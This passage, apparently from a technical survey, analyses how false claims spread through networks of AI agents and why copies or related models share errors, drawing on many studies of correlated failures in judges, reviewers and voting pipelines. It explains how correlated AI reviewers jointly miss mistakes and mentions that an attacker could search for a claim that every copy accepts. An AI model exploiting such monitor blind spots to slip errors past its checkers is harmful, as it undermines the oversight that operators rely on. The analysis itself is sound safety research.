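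They also proved that on large random networks without short loops, assuming independence still gives the right threshold, the right average reach below the threshold and the right size for a large cascade. This is because the links coming into an agent start from different senders, so they are independent of one another. An agent's backward set, the agents from which a message could reach it, therefore has the same distribution as in the independent model. Agent A belongs to B's backward set exactly when B belongs to A's forward set, the agents that a message from A could reach, so the two kinds of set have the same average size. Their distributions can differ, though, and assuming independence overstates the chance of a large cascade.

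The difference can be big. Every row of the table uses the random regular graph of 10,000 agents with ten links each, and an average transmission probability of 15%.

| What varies between agents | Runs with a large cascade | Agents reached in one | Average reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: every contact is independent | 55% | 55% | about 3,050 |
| 15% of agents persuade everyone, the rest no one | 8% | 55% | about 460 |
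| 15% of agents believe everyone, the rest no one | 55% | 8% | about 460 |

The last two rows mirror each other because swapping persuasiveness and credulity reverses every arrow in the network. In *Bounding the Size and Probability of Epidemics on Networks*, Miller (2008) explains that this reversal exchanges the probability of a large cascade with its size. He also found that, in general, probability and size are both greatest when agents are all alike and smallest when they differ as much as possible.

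Treating the contacts as independent overestimates reach, which is reassuring for a safety engineer. *The spatial general epidemic and locally dependent random graphs* (Kuulasmaa, 1982) established an upper bound of this kind for agents that vary in persuasiveness, and Miller extended it to agents that also vary in credulity, as long as the two traits are unrelated. Spreading a correction is harder if a few agents do nearly all the persuading, because most corrections that start with other agents will fail to spread. The designer may need to give each correction to several agents at the start.

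The bound can fail if the most persuasive agents are also the most credulous. Suppose a link transmits a message with probability equal to the sender's persuasiveness times the receiver's credulity, and each adopter has nine onward links. One agent in ten scores 1 on both traits, and the others score 0.2 on both. The agents most likely to accept the message are then also the best at spreading it, so the reproduction number depends on the average product of each agent's two scores. That average is 0.136, so each adopter causes about 1.22 new adoptions and the message can keep spreading. Multiplying the average persuasiveness by the average credulity instead gives 0.28² = 0.078, or about 0.71 new adoptions per adopter, which would wrongly imply that the message dies out.

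Meester and Trapman (2011), in *Bounding basic characteristics of spatial epidemics with a new percolation model*, proved that the independent calculation is safe again on any graph if it uses the larger of these two percentages. Their theorem covers this multiplication rule and several others. Among AI agents, the two traits could easily go together. An agent that runs all day reads more of what others write and writes more itself, while an idle one does neither. A transmission probability measured on random pairs of agents would not reflect this correlation.

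### Copies that all accept or all refuse

Errors are much larger when one factor affects the whole network. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model each send messages to five others and receive messages from five, and on average 10% of contacts persuade the receiver. If contacts are independent, the reproduction number is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 and the average reach is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 agents.

Now suppose the outcome depends entirely on the claim. Every copy accepts 10% of claims, and no copy accepts the others. A test of any single link would still give 10%. But one claim in ten now reaches all 10,000 agents, and the average reach is

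$$0.1\times 10{,}000+0.9\times 1\approx 1{,}001$$

The general rule behind this is Jensen's inequality. If a curve bends upwards, the average of its values is at least its value at the average. Let θ be the shared factor, such as how well a claim suits the model, and *p*<sub>θ</sub> the transmission probability for a given θ. A route of *k* links carries the message with probability *p*<sub>θ</sub><sup>*k*</sup>, which bends upwards, so

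$$\mathbb{E}\left[p_\theta^{\,k}\right]\ \ge\ \left(\mathbb{E}[p_\theta]\right)^{k}$$

The independent calculation is exact for a single link, but the longer the route, the more it can understate the chance that the message gets through. Below the threshold, the formula for average reach, 1/(1 − 5*p*), curves upwards as *p* increases. The average transmission probability is 10% in every row of the next table.

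| Transmission probability in the 10,000-agent network | Average reach |
|---|---|
| 10% for every claim | 2 |
| 5% for half of claims, 15% for the rest | 2.7 |
| 5% for four claims in five, 30% for the fifth | about 930 |
| 0% for nine claims in ten, 100% for the tenth | 1,001 |

The factor can have a large effect without being all-or-nothing. In the third row, most agents still refuse the most persuasive fifth of claims. But a 30% acceptance rate gives these claims a reproduction number of 1.5, and their large cascades account for nearly all of the average. In the second row, the effect is small because no claim passes the 20% threshold.

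Above the threshold, dependence can lower the average reach instead of raising it. If contacts succeed half the time independently, the message reaches about 9,300 agents on average, because each agent hears it from several others and only one of them needs to succeed. If the agents are copies that all accept the same half of claims and refuse the rest, the average is only 5,000. A shared factor makes a long chain more likely to work, but it also makes many alternative routes fail together. With this all-or-nothing factor, the two averages are equal at a transmission probability of about 26%. Engineers who want to contain errors usually work below that point, where assuming independence underestimates the average reach. The same assumption overestimates it for designers who rely on many routes to deliver a correction, because they work above that point.

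A low average may also no longer rule out disasters. With an average reach of 2, at most one claim in 500 could reach 1,000 agents. In the all-or-nothing case, one in ten reaches 10,000. Testing more copies doesn't reveal the problem, because 10,000 copies that receive the same claim provide only one observation of the shared factor. A tester would need to try many different claims, and even with 20, there is a 12% chance that none would spread.

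In the push protocol, a shared factor that makes some messages more persuasive than others lengthens the average propagation time. If each contact persuades its recipient with probability *p*, a message takes about ln *n*/ln(1 + *p*) + (ln *n*)/*p* rounds to reach all *n* agents. For a million agents and *p* = 0.5, that gives the 62 rounds calculated earlier. If *p* is instead 0.1 for half of messages and 0.9 for the rest, its average is still 0.5, but the messages take 283 and 37 rounds respectively, an average of 160. The formula is also convex in *p*, so by Jensen's inequality a shared factor that leaves the average *p* unchanged always lengthens the average time.

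This is worse for both the designer and the safety engineer. The designer waits longer on average for a correction. The engineer needs time to notice an error, and for the most dangerous half of errors has 37 rounds instead of 62. If some messages persuade no one, the average time to reach everyone is infinite, so it is more useful to report how often a message reaches everyone and how long it takes when it does.

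### Agents that act alike without a message

Agents built on the same model can also behave alike before they communicate. This matters most for spread when many copies have the same idea at once or all write to the same recipient.

If many copies come up with an idea independently, it starts from many places. Under push with a million agents, 1,000 simultaneous starts save about ten rounds out of 34, because an idea with one start needs about ten doublings to reach 1,000 agents. The saving is much larger on a graph with long distances. On the ring lattice of 10,000 agents, ten evenly spaced starts cut the time from 1,000 rounds to 100. Ten random starts cut it to about 290, because some of the gaps between them are wider. If every copy comes up with the idea, reach is 100% without any messages. Cutting links would then do nothing to contain it, and assuming that every agent caught the idea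 from another would greatly overestimate transmission.

Writing to the same recipient, by contrast, slows the spread. Suppose all informed agents pick the same random recipient each round. Each agent's choices would still look random, so checking agents individually would not reveal the problem. But at most one new agent learns the message per round, and late in the process most picks go to agents that already have it. Reaching a million agents takes about 14 million rounds on average, compared with 35 when agents choose independently. If the shared recipient never changes, the message stops there unless that agent passes it on.

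Occasional independent choices restore most of the speed. If the agents choose recipients independently in one round out of ten and alike in the others, the message needs about 350 rounds. A designer could make the choices independent by giving each agent its own random numbers, instead of asking the model to choose.

Under pull, if all the uninformed agents ask the same agent in a round, they all learn the message when that agent has it, and none do otherwise. If they share a new random choice each round and only one agent in a million is informed, they wait a million rounds on average. But if they all check the lead's notes and the lead has posted the message there, one round is enough. Having every agent contact the lead stalls the spread when workers push messages, but under pull it can be very useful for distributing a correction. It is just as dangerous if the lead has made a mistake.

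### Bounds that survive

Graph distance still limits how fast a message spreads, whatever the agents have in common. With five recipients per agent, a message can reach at most 5 agents after one round, 25 more after two and so on, so it needs at least six rounds to reach 10,000. In the all-or-nothing example, the claim spreads at close to this maximum speed when every copy accepts it. An engineer can rely on the limit if the graph includes every channel and the message has a single source. With several sources, the limit depends on the distance from the nearest one.

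A bound on reach also survives if the transmission probability has a ceiling that holds after any possible history. Suppose that whatever has happened so far, each contact succeeds with probability at most *p*. If *N*<sub>*t*</sub> agents adopt the message in round *t* and each contacts five others, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}[N_{t+1}]\ \le\ 5p\,\mathbb{E}[N_t]$$

and the average reach is at most 1/(1 − 5*p*) as before, provided 5*p* is below 1. The proof never asks whether contacts are independent. But the ceiling is much harder to establish than an average. In the all-or-nothing example, the first copy accepts a random claim with probability 10%, but once it has accepted, the next one accepts with probability 100%. The only valid ceiling is therefore 1, which gives no limit on reach.

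An engineer could cap *p* from outside the agents with a filter that uses its own random numbers to discard 85% of deliveries. This would keep *p* at or below 15%, even for a claim that every copy believes, and limit the average reach to four agents. But the filter would also discard 85% of corrections and ordinary work, and agents could defeat it by resending unanswered messages. It might be practical between teams that rarely need to communicate, but hardly within a team.

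It is more practical to average over the shared factor, θ. For each value of θ, contacts may be close to independent, in which case the usual theorem gives a bound on reach. Where the theorem gives no useful bound, the size of the network can be used instead. The average of these bounds over θ is a valid bound on average reach. In a network of 10,000 agents, if all copies would accept one claim in 1,000, that claim adds ten agents to the average. The result therefore depends mostly on rare claims, which are hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one claim in 1,000 spreads everywhere, a tester would need to try about 3,000 different claims and find none that do. Even that would not protect against an attacker, who can search for a claim that spreads everywhere.

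The spectral bounds of Lemonnier and colleagues hold unchanged under some forms of dependence between links. Their 2016 version covers what they call random graphs with local positive correlation, which meet two conditions. Two links may depend on each other only if they share a sender, share a receiver or join the same two agents in opposite directions. The probability that a link transmits, given the state of all other links, must also never fall when more of those links transmit.

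Varying persuasiveness satisfies both conditions, and so does varying credulity. For agents that stay active for different lengths of time, the result is particularly simple. Let β be the rate at which each link transmits, ρ(*A*) the spectral radius of the adjacency matrix and *D* the time an adopter stays active. The network is below the threshold if

$$\beta\,\rho(A)\,\mathbb{E}[D]<1$$

whatever the distribution of *D*. An engineer would need to know only how long agents stay active on average.

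The proof uses the two conditions at different points. Positive correlation preserves the inequality behind the earlier bounds, that an agent's neighbours are at least as likely to fail together as they would be if independent. The proof then splits the chance that neighbour *j* has the message and passes it to agent *i* into two factors:

$$P(j\text{ has it and passes it on})=P(j\text{ has it})\times P(\text{link from }j\text{ to }i\text{ transmits})$$

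This split depends on the rule about distant links. If all agents run on one model, the fact that *j* accepted a claim is evidence that the claim suits the model, so *i* is more likely to accept it too, and the true chance is higher than the product. The product is also too low when persuasive agents are also credulous, because the links into and out of *j* then both depend on *j*'s character, even though they share neither a sender nor a receiver.

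Lemonnier and colleagues leave open whether the bounds would hold with positive correlation over larger neighbourhoods. The bounds can't hold when the correlation extends across the whole network. In the 10,000-agent example, the spectral radius in their theorem is about 0.53, so the bounds would limit the average reach to 2.1 agents from a random source and about 107 from the worst one. The all-or-nothing factor produces an average reach of 1,001 agents. The question remains open for intermediate cases, such as teams that each run on a different model.

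### Certifying a pipeline without independence

Engineers usually estimate the reliability of a chain of agents by multiplying the reliabilities of its members, which assumes that the agents fail independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a method that does not need this assumption, though an earlier version of the framework relied on it.

They first tested the premise on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed over to another, with fixed rules for scoring the results. When both agents ran on mistral-small-24b, a small open model, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the association between their failures. Choosing that model from a different company made no further significant difference. Some of the joint failures may come from mistakes that the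 first agent passed on, or from hard tasks, so the comparison between model pairings is better evidence of a shared factor than the 90% figure.

When agents tend to succeed or fail together, multiplying their reliabilities underestimates the reliability of a chain in which every agent must succeed, which is a safe error. Assuming independence is unsafe for backups, because reviewers with the same blind spots miss a mistake together more often than the product of their individual miss rates. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that the measured association would raise the failure rate from about 34% to 37% in a vote among three agents that each succeed 61% of the time, where at least two must succeed.

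A false claim crosses a route only if every agent on it accepts the claim, so the calculation is the same as for a chain in which every agent must succeed. If the product of the agents' individual probabilities is too low, it understates the chain's reliability, which is a safe error, but for false claims it understates the spread and makes the system look safer than it is. The reassuring result about pipelines therefore doesn't apply to the spread of errors through the same pipeline.

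Without any knowledge of the dependence, only wide limits remain. For *m* agents with reliabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*m*</sub>,

$$\max\left(0,\ \sum_i p_i-(m-1)\right)\ \le\ P(\text{all succeed})\ \le\ \min_i p_i$$

Four agents that are each 75% reliable could all succeed together anywhere between 0% and 75% of the time. The independent figure is 32%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range by measuring how often groups of agents succeed on the same task. Suppose three agents each succeed on 60% of tasks, and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. The first agent shares 46.5% with the second and 46.5% with the third, but succeeds on only 60%, so all three must succeed together on at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of tasks. They can't all succeed on more than 46.5%, because no pair does.

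Linear programming extends this calculation to longer chains. Four agents have 16 possible combinations of success and failure. The program finds the lowest chance that all four succeed, given any probabilities for these combinations that fit the measurements within their margins of error. On the paper's four-stage data, measurements of single agents and pairs guaranteed a success rate of at least 24.6%. Adding measurements of groups of three raised this minimum to 41.2%.

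A common alternative is to fit a standard model of dependence and use its prediction. In the three-agent example, one such model gives 39.2%, although the true figure could be 33%. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that if the model's figure is too high, more data makes the supposed guarantee less reliable, because the margin of error shrinks around the wrong number until the guarantee almost always lies above the true figure.

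The linear program assumes no particular dependence between agents, but it assumes that tasks are independent draws from a fixed mix. It therefore allows a shared factor that changes from task to task, but not one that lasts for weeks, such as a model update. To test this assumption, Bhardwaj and colleagues allowed for related tasks causing a loss of precision 1.31 times the largest they had measured, which lowered the guarantee by at most 2.69 percentage points. They also limit each certificate to the tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents used in the test.

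A second certificate lets operators watch results as they arrive and stop at any time. Its only assumption is about the chance of success given everything that has happened so far, much like the ceiling on transmission above. In the paper's tests, it wrongly certified a system in at most 4.7% of cases.

For messages, the program would have to find the highest chance that all agents on a route accept a claim, instead of the lowest chance that they all succeed. That could work for a short chain. Suppose three agents each accept 10% of false claims, and in tests both agents in each pair accept the same false claim 2% of the time. All three can then accept at most 2% of false claims, however the agents depend on one another. The method is impractical for a large network because the number of combinations doubles with each added agent and passes a billion at 30 agents.

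Pair measurements alone are also a poor guide to reach in a large network. In the 10,000-agent example, any two copies would both accept 1% of claims if they decided independently. Suppose tests found 2% instead. A model could produce that figure if its copies all accepted the same 1.2% of claims and decided independently on the rest, accepting them 8.9% of the time. The average reach would then be about 124 agents instead of 2.

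## Measurements of how often AI models err and act alike

How far a false claim can spread depends heavily on how alike the agents are, which has to be measured because it can't be derived from a theorem. Most researchers who have measured it gave models questions with known answers and counted the mistakes the models shared.

### Three measures of shared error

Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong, and both are wrong on 12%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4%. The ratio of actual to expected joint errors is therefore 3.

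A second measure is the correlation between the two models' errors. Write 1 for each question a model gets wrong and 0 for each one it gets right, then correlate the two lists. With error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a joint error rate *p*₁₂,

$$r=\frac{p_{12}-p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

In the example, *r* is 0.08/0.16 = 0.5. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same questions.

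The third measure is agreement when both err, the share of questions both models got wrong on which they chose the same wrong answer. Agents that give the same wrong answer seem to confirm each other, whereas differing answers show that at least one of them is wrong. The measure is useless for yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers are always the same.

The ratio can make accurate models look more alike than they are. If the two models' error rates were 5% instead of 20%, the same correlation of 0.5 would give a ratio of 10.5. The correlation, however, is limited when error rates differ. If one model errs on 10% of questions and the other on 40%, *r* can't exceed 0.41, even if the worse model also misses every question the better one misses. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that unequal failure rates can reverse which of two pairs of models looks more alike.

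### Similar mistakes from different models

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The random baseline is somewhat too low, because many questions have one especially tempting wrong answer.

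More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. On the second leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company added only 2 points.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured correlations between the errors of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

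Other panels gave both lower and higher figures. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average of 0.21 for ten open-weight models that judged which of two responses was better, and between 0.13 and 0.28 across smaller groups of judges. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, found correlations from 0.53 to 0.69 among GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B. The three models used search results to settle 1,189 prediction-market questions about events that had already happened. A confidence-weighted vote was right 83.4% of the time, one percentage point better than the best model alone. Three independent models as good as the best one would have reached about 92%.

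Kota gave all three models the same search results, which probably explains part of the high correlation. A misleading article can cause the same error in models that have nothing else in common. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) reports a simulation of the extreme case, in which three reviewers all received the same faulty observation and the failure rate of their two-out-of-three vote rose from 0.4% to 99.6%.

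Shared data can have the same effect on much simpler programs. *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell and colleagues, 2026) studied a triage system with three agents. Two of them were wrong on 19.3% and 19.7% of 82,332 test cases, and both were wrong on 13.4%, 3.5 times the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.61. More than half of the system's errors occurred when the agents agreed, so an operator who reviewed only disagreements would have missed them. The agents were classical learning programs, such as a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), so the numbers don't carry over to language models. But the study does show that using different algorithms is not enough to make errors independent.

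### Copies of one model and hard questions

Beaumaster and Schrater tested copies of five models on reading players' intentions in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. The models read the opening rounds of 250 games and had to work out which of two hinting conventions each player was using. The table shows how often three copies of a model all misread the same player.

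| Model | Error rate | All three copies wrong | Ratio to independence | Ratio predicted from shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 37% | 17.8% | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 15.7% | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28% | 16.4% | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21% | 13.9% | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21% | 16.2% | 18.6 | 11.2 |

The last column comes from a statistical model that assumes some players are harder to read than others for every AI model, and that copies of the same AI model have nothing else in common. Difficulty accounts for the whole ratio for the two weakest models. For Opus 5.5, it accounts for a factor of 11.2, and blind spots specific to that model account for a further factor of 1.66.

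The ratio rose steeply mostly because the rate of joint failure predicted by independence fell, while the actual rate hardly changed. Among players who had received a hint, and so had given some evidence of their convention, the error rate fell from 32% for GPT-5.4-mini to 11% for Opus 5.5. The rate at which all three copies were wrong fell from 16% to 9%, whereas independence predicts a fall from 3.4% to 0.15%. Opus 5.5 made far fewer of the errors that another copy might have caught. Letting it reason at maximum effort, with 13 times as many tokens, changed almost nothing.

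For the quarter of players who received no hint, most copies answered "A", the convention listed first. The copies shared this default without any evidence for it, and agents that check only whether they agree could easily mistake it for a finding.

Kohli attributes much less to difficulty. Shuffling each model's errors among items of similar difficulty reduced the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty alone would produce only a small correlation. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, whereas Beaumaster and Schrater inferred it from the models' own errors. An item that people find easy and every model gets wrong therefore counts as a shared error in Kohli's analysis and as a hard item in Beaumaster and Schrater's. This makes the two results compatible. It also means that all the models would be equally ill-equipped to catch a false claim about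 such an item.

People share errors too. In the same study, three people labelling images were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. When people judged emotions or forecast events, this happened 2.7 times as often.

### A much lower estimate

Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, put the correlation between copies of one model at no more than about 0.06. They did not compare the copies' errors directly. Instead, they had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, update a set of numbers over 12 steps, either in a chain with one agent per step or with four agents per step. The total error was 1.77 times as large in the chain as in a star, where a judge combined the four agents' proposals. If combining *k* proposals averages out their independent errors, this ratio should be

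$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}}$$

which is 2 for four independent agents and 1 for four identical ones.

However, solving for *r* with a ratio of 1.77 gives 0.09, not 0.06. A second design, in which four agents discussed their proposals and then voted, had a ratio of 1.69, which gives 0.13. The results also varied a lot between runs. With 100 runs per design, a 95% range for *r* in the star is 0 to about 0.3, which would include the average for the ten open-weight judges.

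Even a precise value might be low because the judge redid the calculation itself. Any mistakes it fixed that way would look like the benefit of averaging independent errors. The value also reflects the size of numerical errors, which random sampling partly causes, while the other studies count wrong answers. Copies of a model can make independent arithmetic errors and still share every misconception about a contract.

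### Correlation that conversation creates

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, compared how the same groups of agents answered questions when they exchanged messages and when each agent answered alone. They used five sets of questions and several communication graphs, including chains and trees. Communication could cause correlated failures and false consensus. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, agents in a chain agreed more often than their accuracy justified. On mathematics problems, by contrast, agents that answered alone gave scattered wrong answers, so the most common answer's share of the vote understated how often it was right.

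Kota's three models also did worse when they debated before answering. Their accuracy fell to about 76%, below that of any single model, as confidently wrong models persuaded correct ones to switch. Beaumaster and Schrater found a similar but weaker pattern among human forecasters. Those on the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as those on different teams, while sharing only the same training made no difference. People may have chosen their teams, so the association may not be causal.

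A correlation measured after agents have exchanged messages partly reflects information that spread between them. Using it as the shared factor in a model of contagion would count the effect of those messages twice. Bhardwaj and colleagues' correlation of 0.92 between two copies has this problem, because the second copy worked from what the first handed over. Separate runs in which the agents exchange no messages are a better source for the shared factor.

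### How many independent checkers a group is worth

Correlation reduces the value of each extra vote. Suppose *k* agents each vote 1 or 0, every vote has variance *v*, and every pair has correlation *r*. The variance of the average vote, as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it, adds up *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances:

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\,v+k(k-1)\,r\,v\right]=\frac{v\,[1+(k-1)r]}{k}$$

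The average of *n* independent votes has variance *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

As *k* grows, this approaches but never exceeds 1/*r*. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula applies directly to average errors only if all agents' errors have the same variance, which is roughly true when their error rates are similar.

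| Group | Correlation | Effective number | Limit for any group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight judges (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Nine judges, seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Three models with the same search results (Kota) | 0.53 to 0.69 | 1.3 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| Two copies in a hand-over (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | 0.92 | 1.04 | 1.1 |

Suppose a false message reaches five peers, each of which misses it 30% of the time, and any one of them can stop it by objecting. If their errors were independent, all five would miss it 0.24% of the time. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, the five are equivalent to only about two independent peers.

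The effective number describes how precise an average vote is. How often all five peers miss the message also depends on the form of the dependence between their errors. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses a model in which all agents act as one with probability *r* and independently otherwise. With *r* = 0.39, all five peers miss the message in 0.39 × 30% + 0.61 × 0.24% = 11.8% of cases. If the messages instead vary smoothly in how hard they are to catch (following a beta distribution), the figure is 7.3%. Both are at least 30 times the 0.24% expected if the peers erred independently. With 20 peers, the figure barely changes in the first model, at 11.7%, but falls to 1.7% in the second. Pairwise correlations, which are the same in both models, therefore can't show whether more reviewers would help.

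### When no degree is both accurate and safe

The same arithmetic affects the range of safe degrees in Niu and colleagues' model. In their example of 32 moderately credulous agents with signals that were right 65% of the time, degrees from 16 to 24 gave 90% accuracy without letting errors grow, if votes were independent.

At degree 24, an agent has 25 signals, including its own. It needs the equivalent of 17 independent signals, and under the effective-number formula it falls short once *r* exceeds 0.02. Under the all-or-nothing model, *r* can be higher. In that model, 25 signals give 94% accuracy when they are independent and 65% when they all move together, so average accuracy stays above 90% until *r* reaches 0.14. Past that point, no degree is both accurate enough and safe, because adding neighbours would break the safety limit. If *r* is above 0.29, no number of neighbours is enough,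 even without the safety limit.

Most of the measured correlations between different models are above both thresholds. Kohli's correlation is especially relevant because the judges in that study were right 64% to 72% of the time, close to the 65% in the example.

More accurate agents may restore the range. With signals that are right 80% of the time and a correlation of 0.39, six neighbours are enough in the all-or-nothing model. They still aren't enough under the effective-number formula, because the target takes five independent votes and that correlation allows the equivalent of at most 2.6. Kim and colleagues also found that accuracy and correlation tend to rise together, so upgrading every agent may raise *r*.

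### Eleven agents and a correlation of 0.99

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) propose splitting a job into small steps and having several agents vote on each one, aiming for at most 3.4 failures per million steps. They state that 11 agents, each wrong 5% of the time, could meet this target even with an error correlation of about 0.99.

Their formula for the failure rate is the all-or-nothing model again. With individual error rate *p* and independent failure rate *P*,

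$$P_{\text{fail}}=(1-r)\,P+r\,p$$

For 11 independent agents, *P* is 5.8 per million, which already misses the target. The rest of the table follows from the formula.

| Error correlation | Failures per million steps, 11 agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 |
| 0.01 | 506 |
| 0.08 | 4,005 |
| 0.1 | 5,005 |
| 0.99 | 49,500 |

At a correlation of 0.1, the vote's failure rate is about 0.005, nearly 1,500 times the target. At a correlation of 0.99, the vote is hardly better than a single agent, which has a failure rate of 0.05.

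The mistake is in the step that solves for the correlation. With *T* as the target, the largest tolerable correlation is (*T* − *P*)/(*p* − *P*), but Patel and colleagues print (*p* − *T*)/(*p* − *P*), which is one minus the correct value. With 13 agents, independent voting would meet the target, and the largest tolerable correlation would be about 0.00005.

The formula is not an upper bound, although the paper calls it one. For agents from different model families, the paper gives a correlation of 0.08. At that correlation, the formula gives a failure rate of 0.40%, while the rate is 0.24% if steps vary smoothly in difficulty. The same pairwise correlation could produce a rate of 2.3% if exactly six of the 11 agents tended to err together.

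Patel and colleagues also report 3.4 failures per million steps on three kinds of business task, far below the roughly 4,000 per million calculated from their formula and their own correlation. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 880,000 checked steps without a failure.

### Whether mixing vendors helps

Patel and colleagues give the most optimistic figures for diversity. They report that correlation falls from 0.42 to 0.18 when copies of one model sample their answers more randomly, and to about 0.08 when agents come from different model families. The other studies, including Kohli's study of nine judges from seven families, found much less independence between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

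Using a different model seems to help, though in Bhardwaj and colleagues' hand-over tests, using a different vendor gave no significant further benefit. In Beaumaster and Schrater's test, observers drawn from four different Claude models all misread a hinted player 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for copies of Opus 5.5, even though the mixed team was less accurate on average. Mixing models removed the blind spots specific to one model, but not the errors on players that every model found hard. Replacing one of the four with GPT-5.4-mini, from another vendor, left the figure at 7.5%. GPT-5.4-mini was the least accurate model, so the benefit of its different errors may have offset its extra mistakes.

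A vendor's name is a crude guide to how a model works. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better one by comparing the models' writing. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the responses in pairs, as a file archiver would. Two texts compress well together when they share many patterns. They repeated the comparison on scrambled text to remove similarities that come only from how often each character appears.

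Tieman and Markou then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks. Their measure of shared failure is 0 when two models give the same wrong answers only as often as chance predicts, and 1 at the maximum. It averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for the pairs that wrote least alike. Differences in the meaning of the responses predicted almost nothing, with averages of 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance predicts. Tieman and Markou did not test whether teams assembled this way perform better.

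An engineer choosing a model to review another model's work would do better to compare the candidates' errors on the actual task than to rely on using different vendors. Giving the reviewer its own sources would also help, because two models that read the same misleading document can make the same mistake even if they usually err differently.

### Answers and adoption

Nearly all of these numbers describe how models answer questions, but the theorems on reach depend on how often agents adopt a message and whether they adopt the same ones. Correlation between agents' answers may differ from correlation between their adoptions. Two agents may both know that the contract ends in May, and so share no error, yet both accept a confident message that it ends in March. Two others may make the same mistakes when working alone but differ in how readily they believe a colleague.

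When two AI models share wrong answers, the receiver of a false claim could plausibly accept it more easily if it matches what the receiver would have answered anyway. Measuring this effect requires sending the claim to the receiver.

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measured how often agents adopted a wrong answer in debates among three agents, one of which had received misinformation. When the misinformed agent gave the wrong answer that the misinformation was meant to produce and another agent disagreed, the disagreeing agent switched to that answer in the next turn 32% of the time if it ran on Llama-3.3-70B and 10% if it ran on GLM-4.7-Flash, on the same set of questions. Agents thus differ considerably in how readily they adopt wrong answers, as they do in how readily they copy cheats. But these are average rates, so they don't show whether different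 agents accept the same claims.

To measure how often copies of a model err alike, a researcher would have to send each of many claims separately to several copies, and analyse the true claims apart from the false ones. Pooling the two makes accurate models look highly correlated only because every copy accepts true claims and rejects false ones, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains for repeated judgments by one model.

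## Simulations built on measured responses of language models

A researcher can measure how readily an agent adopts a claim by sending it the claim many times and counting how often it accepts. Repeating this with different numbers of the agent's contacts having already adopted the claim gives the agent's response function, which is the probability of adoption for each number. Simulated agents can then adopt the claim at random with these probabilities, so measuring one agent is enough to model a network of thousands.

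### Measuring one agent

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) measured how mistral:7b, a small open language model, reacts to posts on a social network. They asked the model to play a user who wants to maximise engagement, showed it a post, told it how many of the accounts it follows supported the post (2 out of 10, for example), and asked whether it would reshare the post. They varied the number of followed accounts, using 147 different values between 1 and 155, and tested every possible number of supporters for each value. They asked each question 200 times, which took about two million queries per post.

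A quicker method is to read the probabilities directly. Before a language model writes a word, it computes a score for each candidate. If only two answers are possible, with scores *a* for adopting and *b* for declining, then

$$P(\text{adopt})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. One reading of the scores replaces hundreds of queries. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, used this method with two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B. They told the model how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast, such as that it would be 22°C in Boston the next day, and asked whether it accepted the forecast too.

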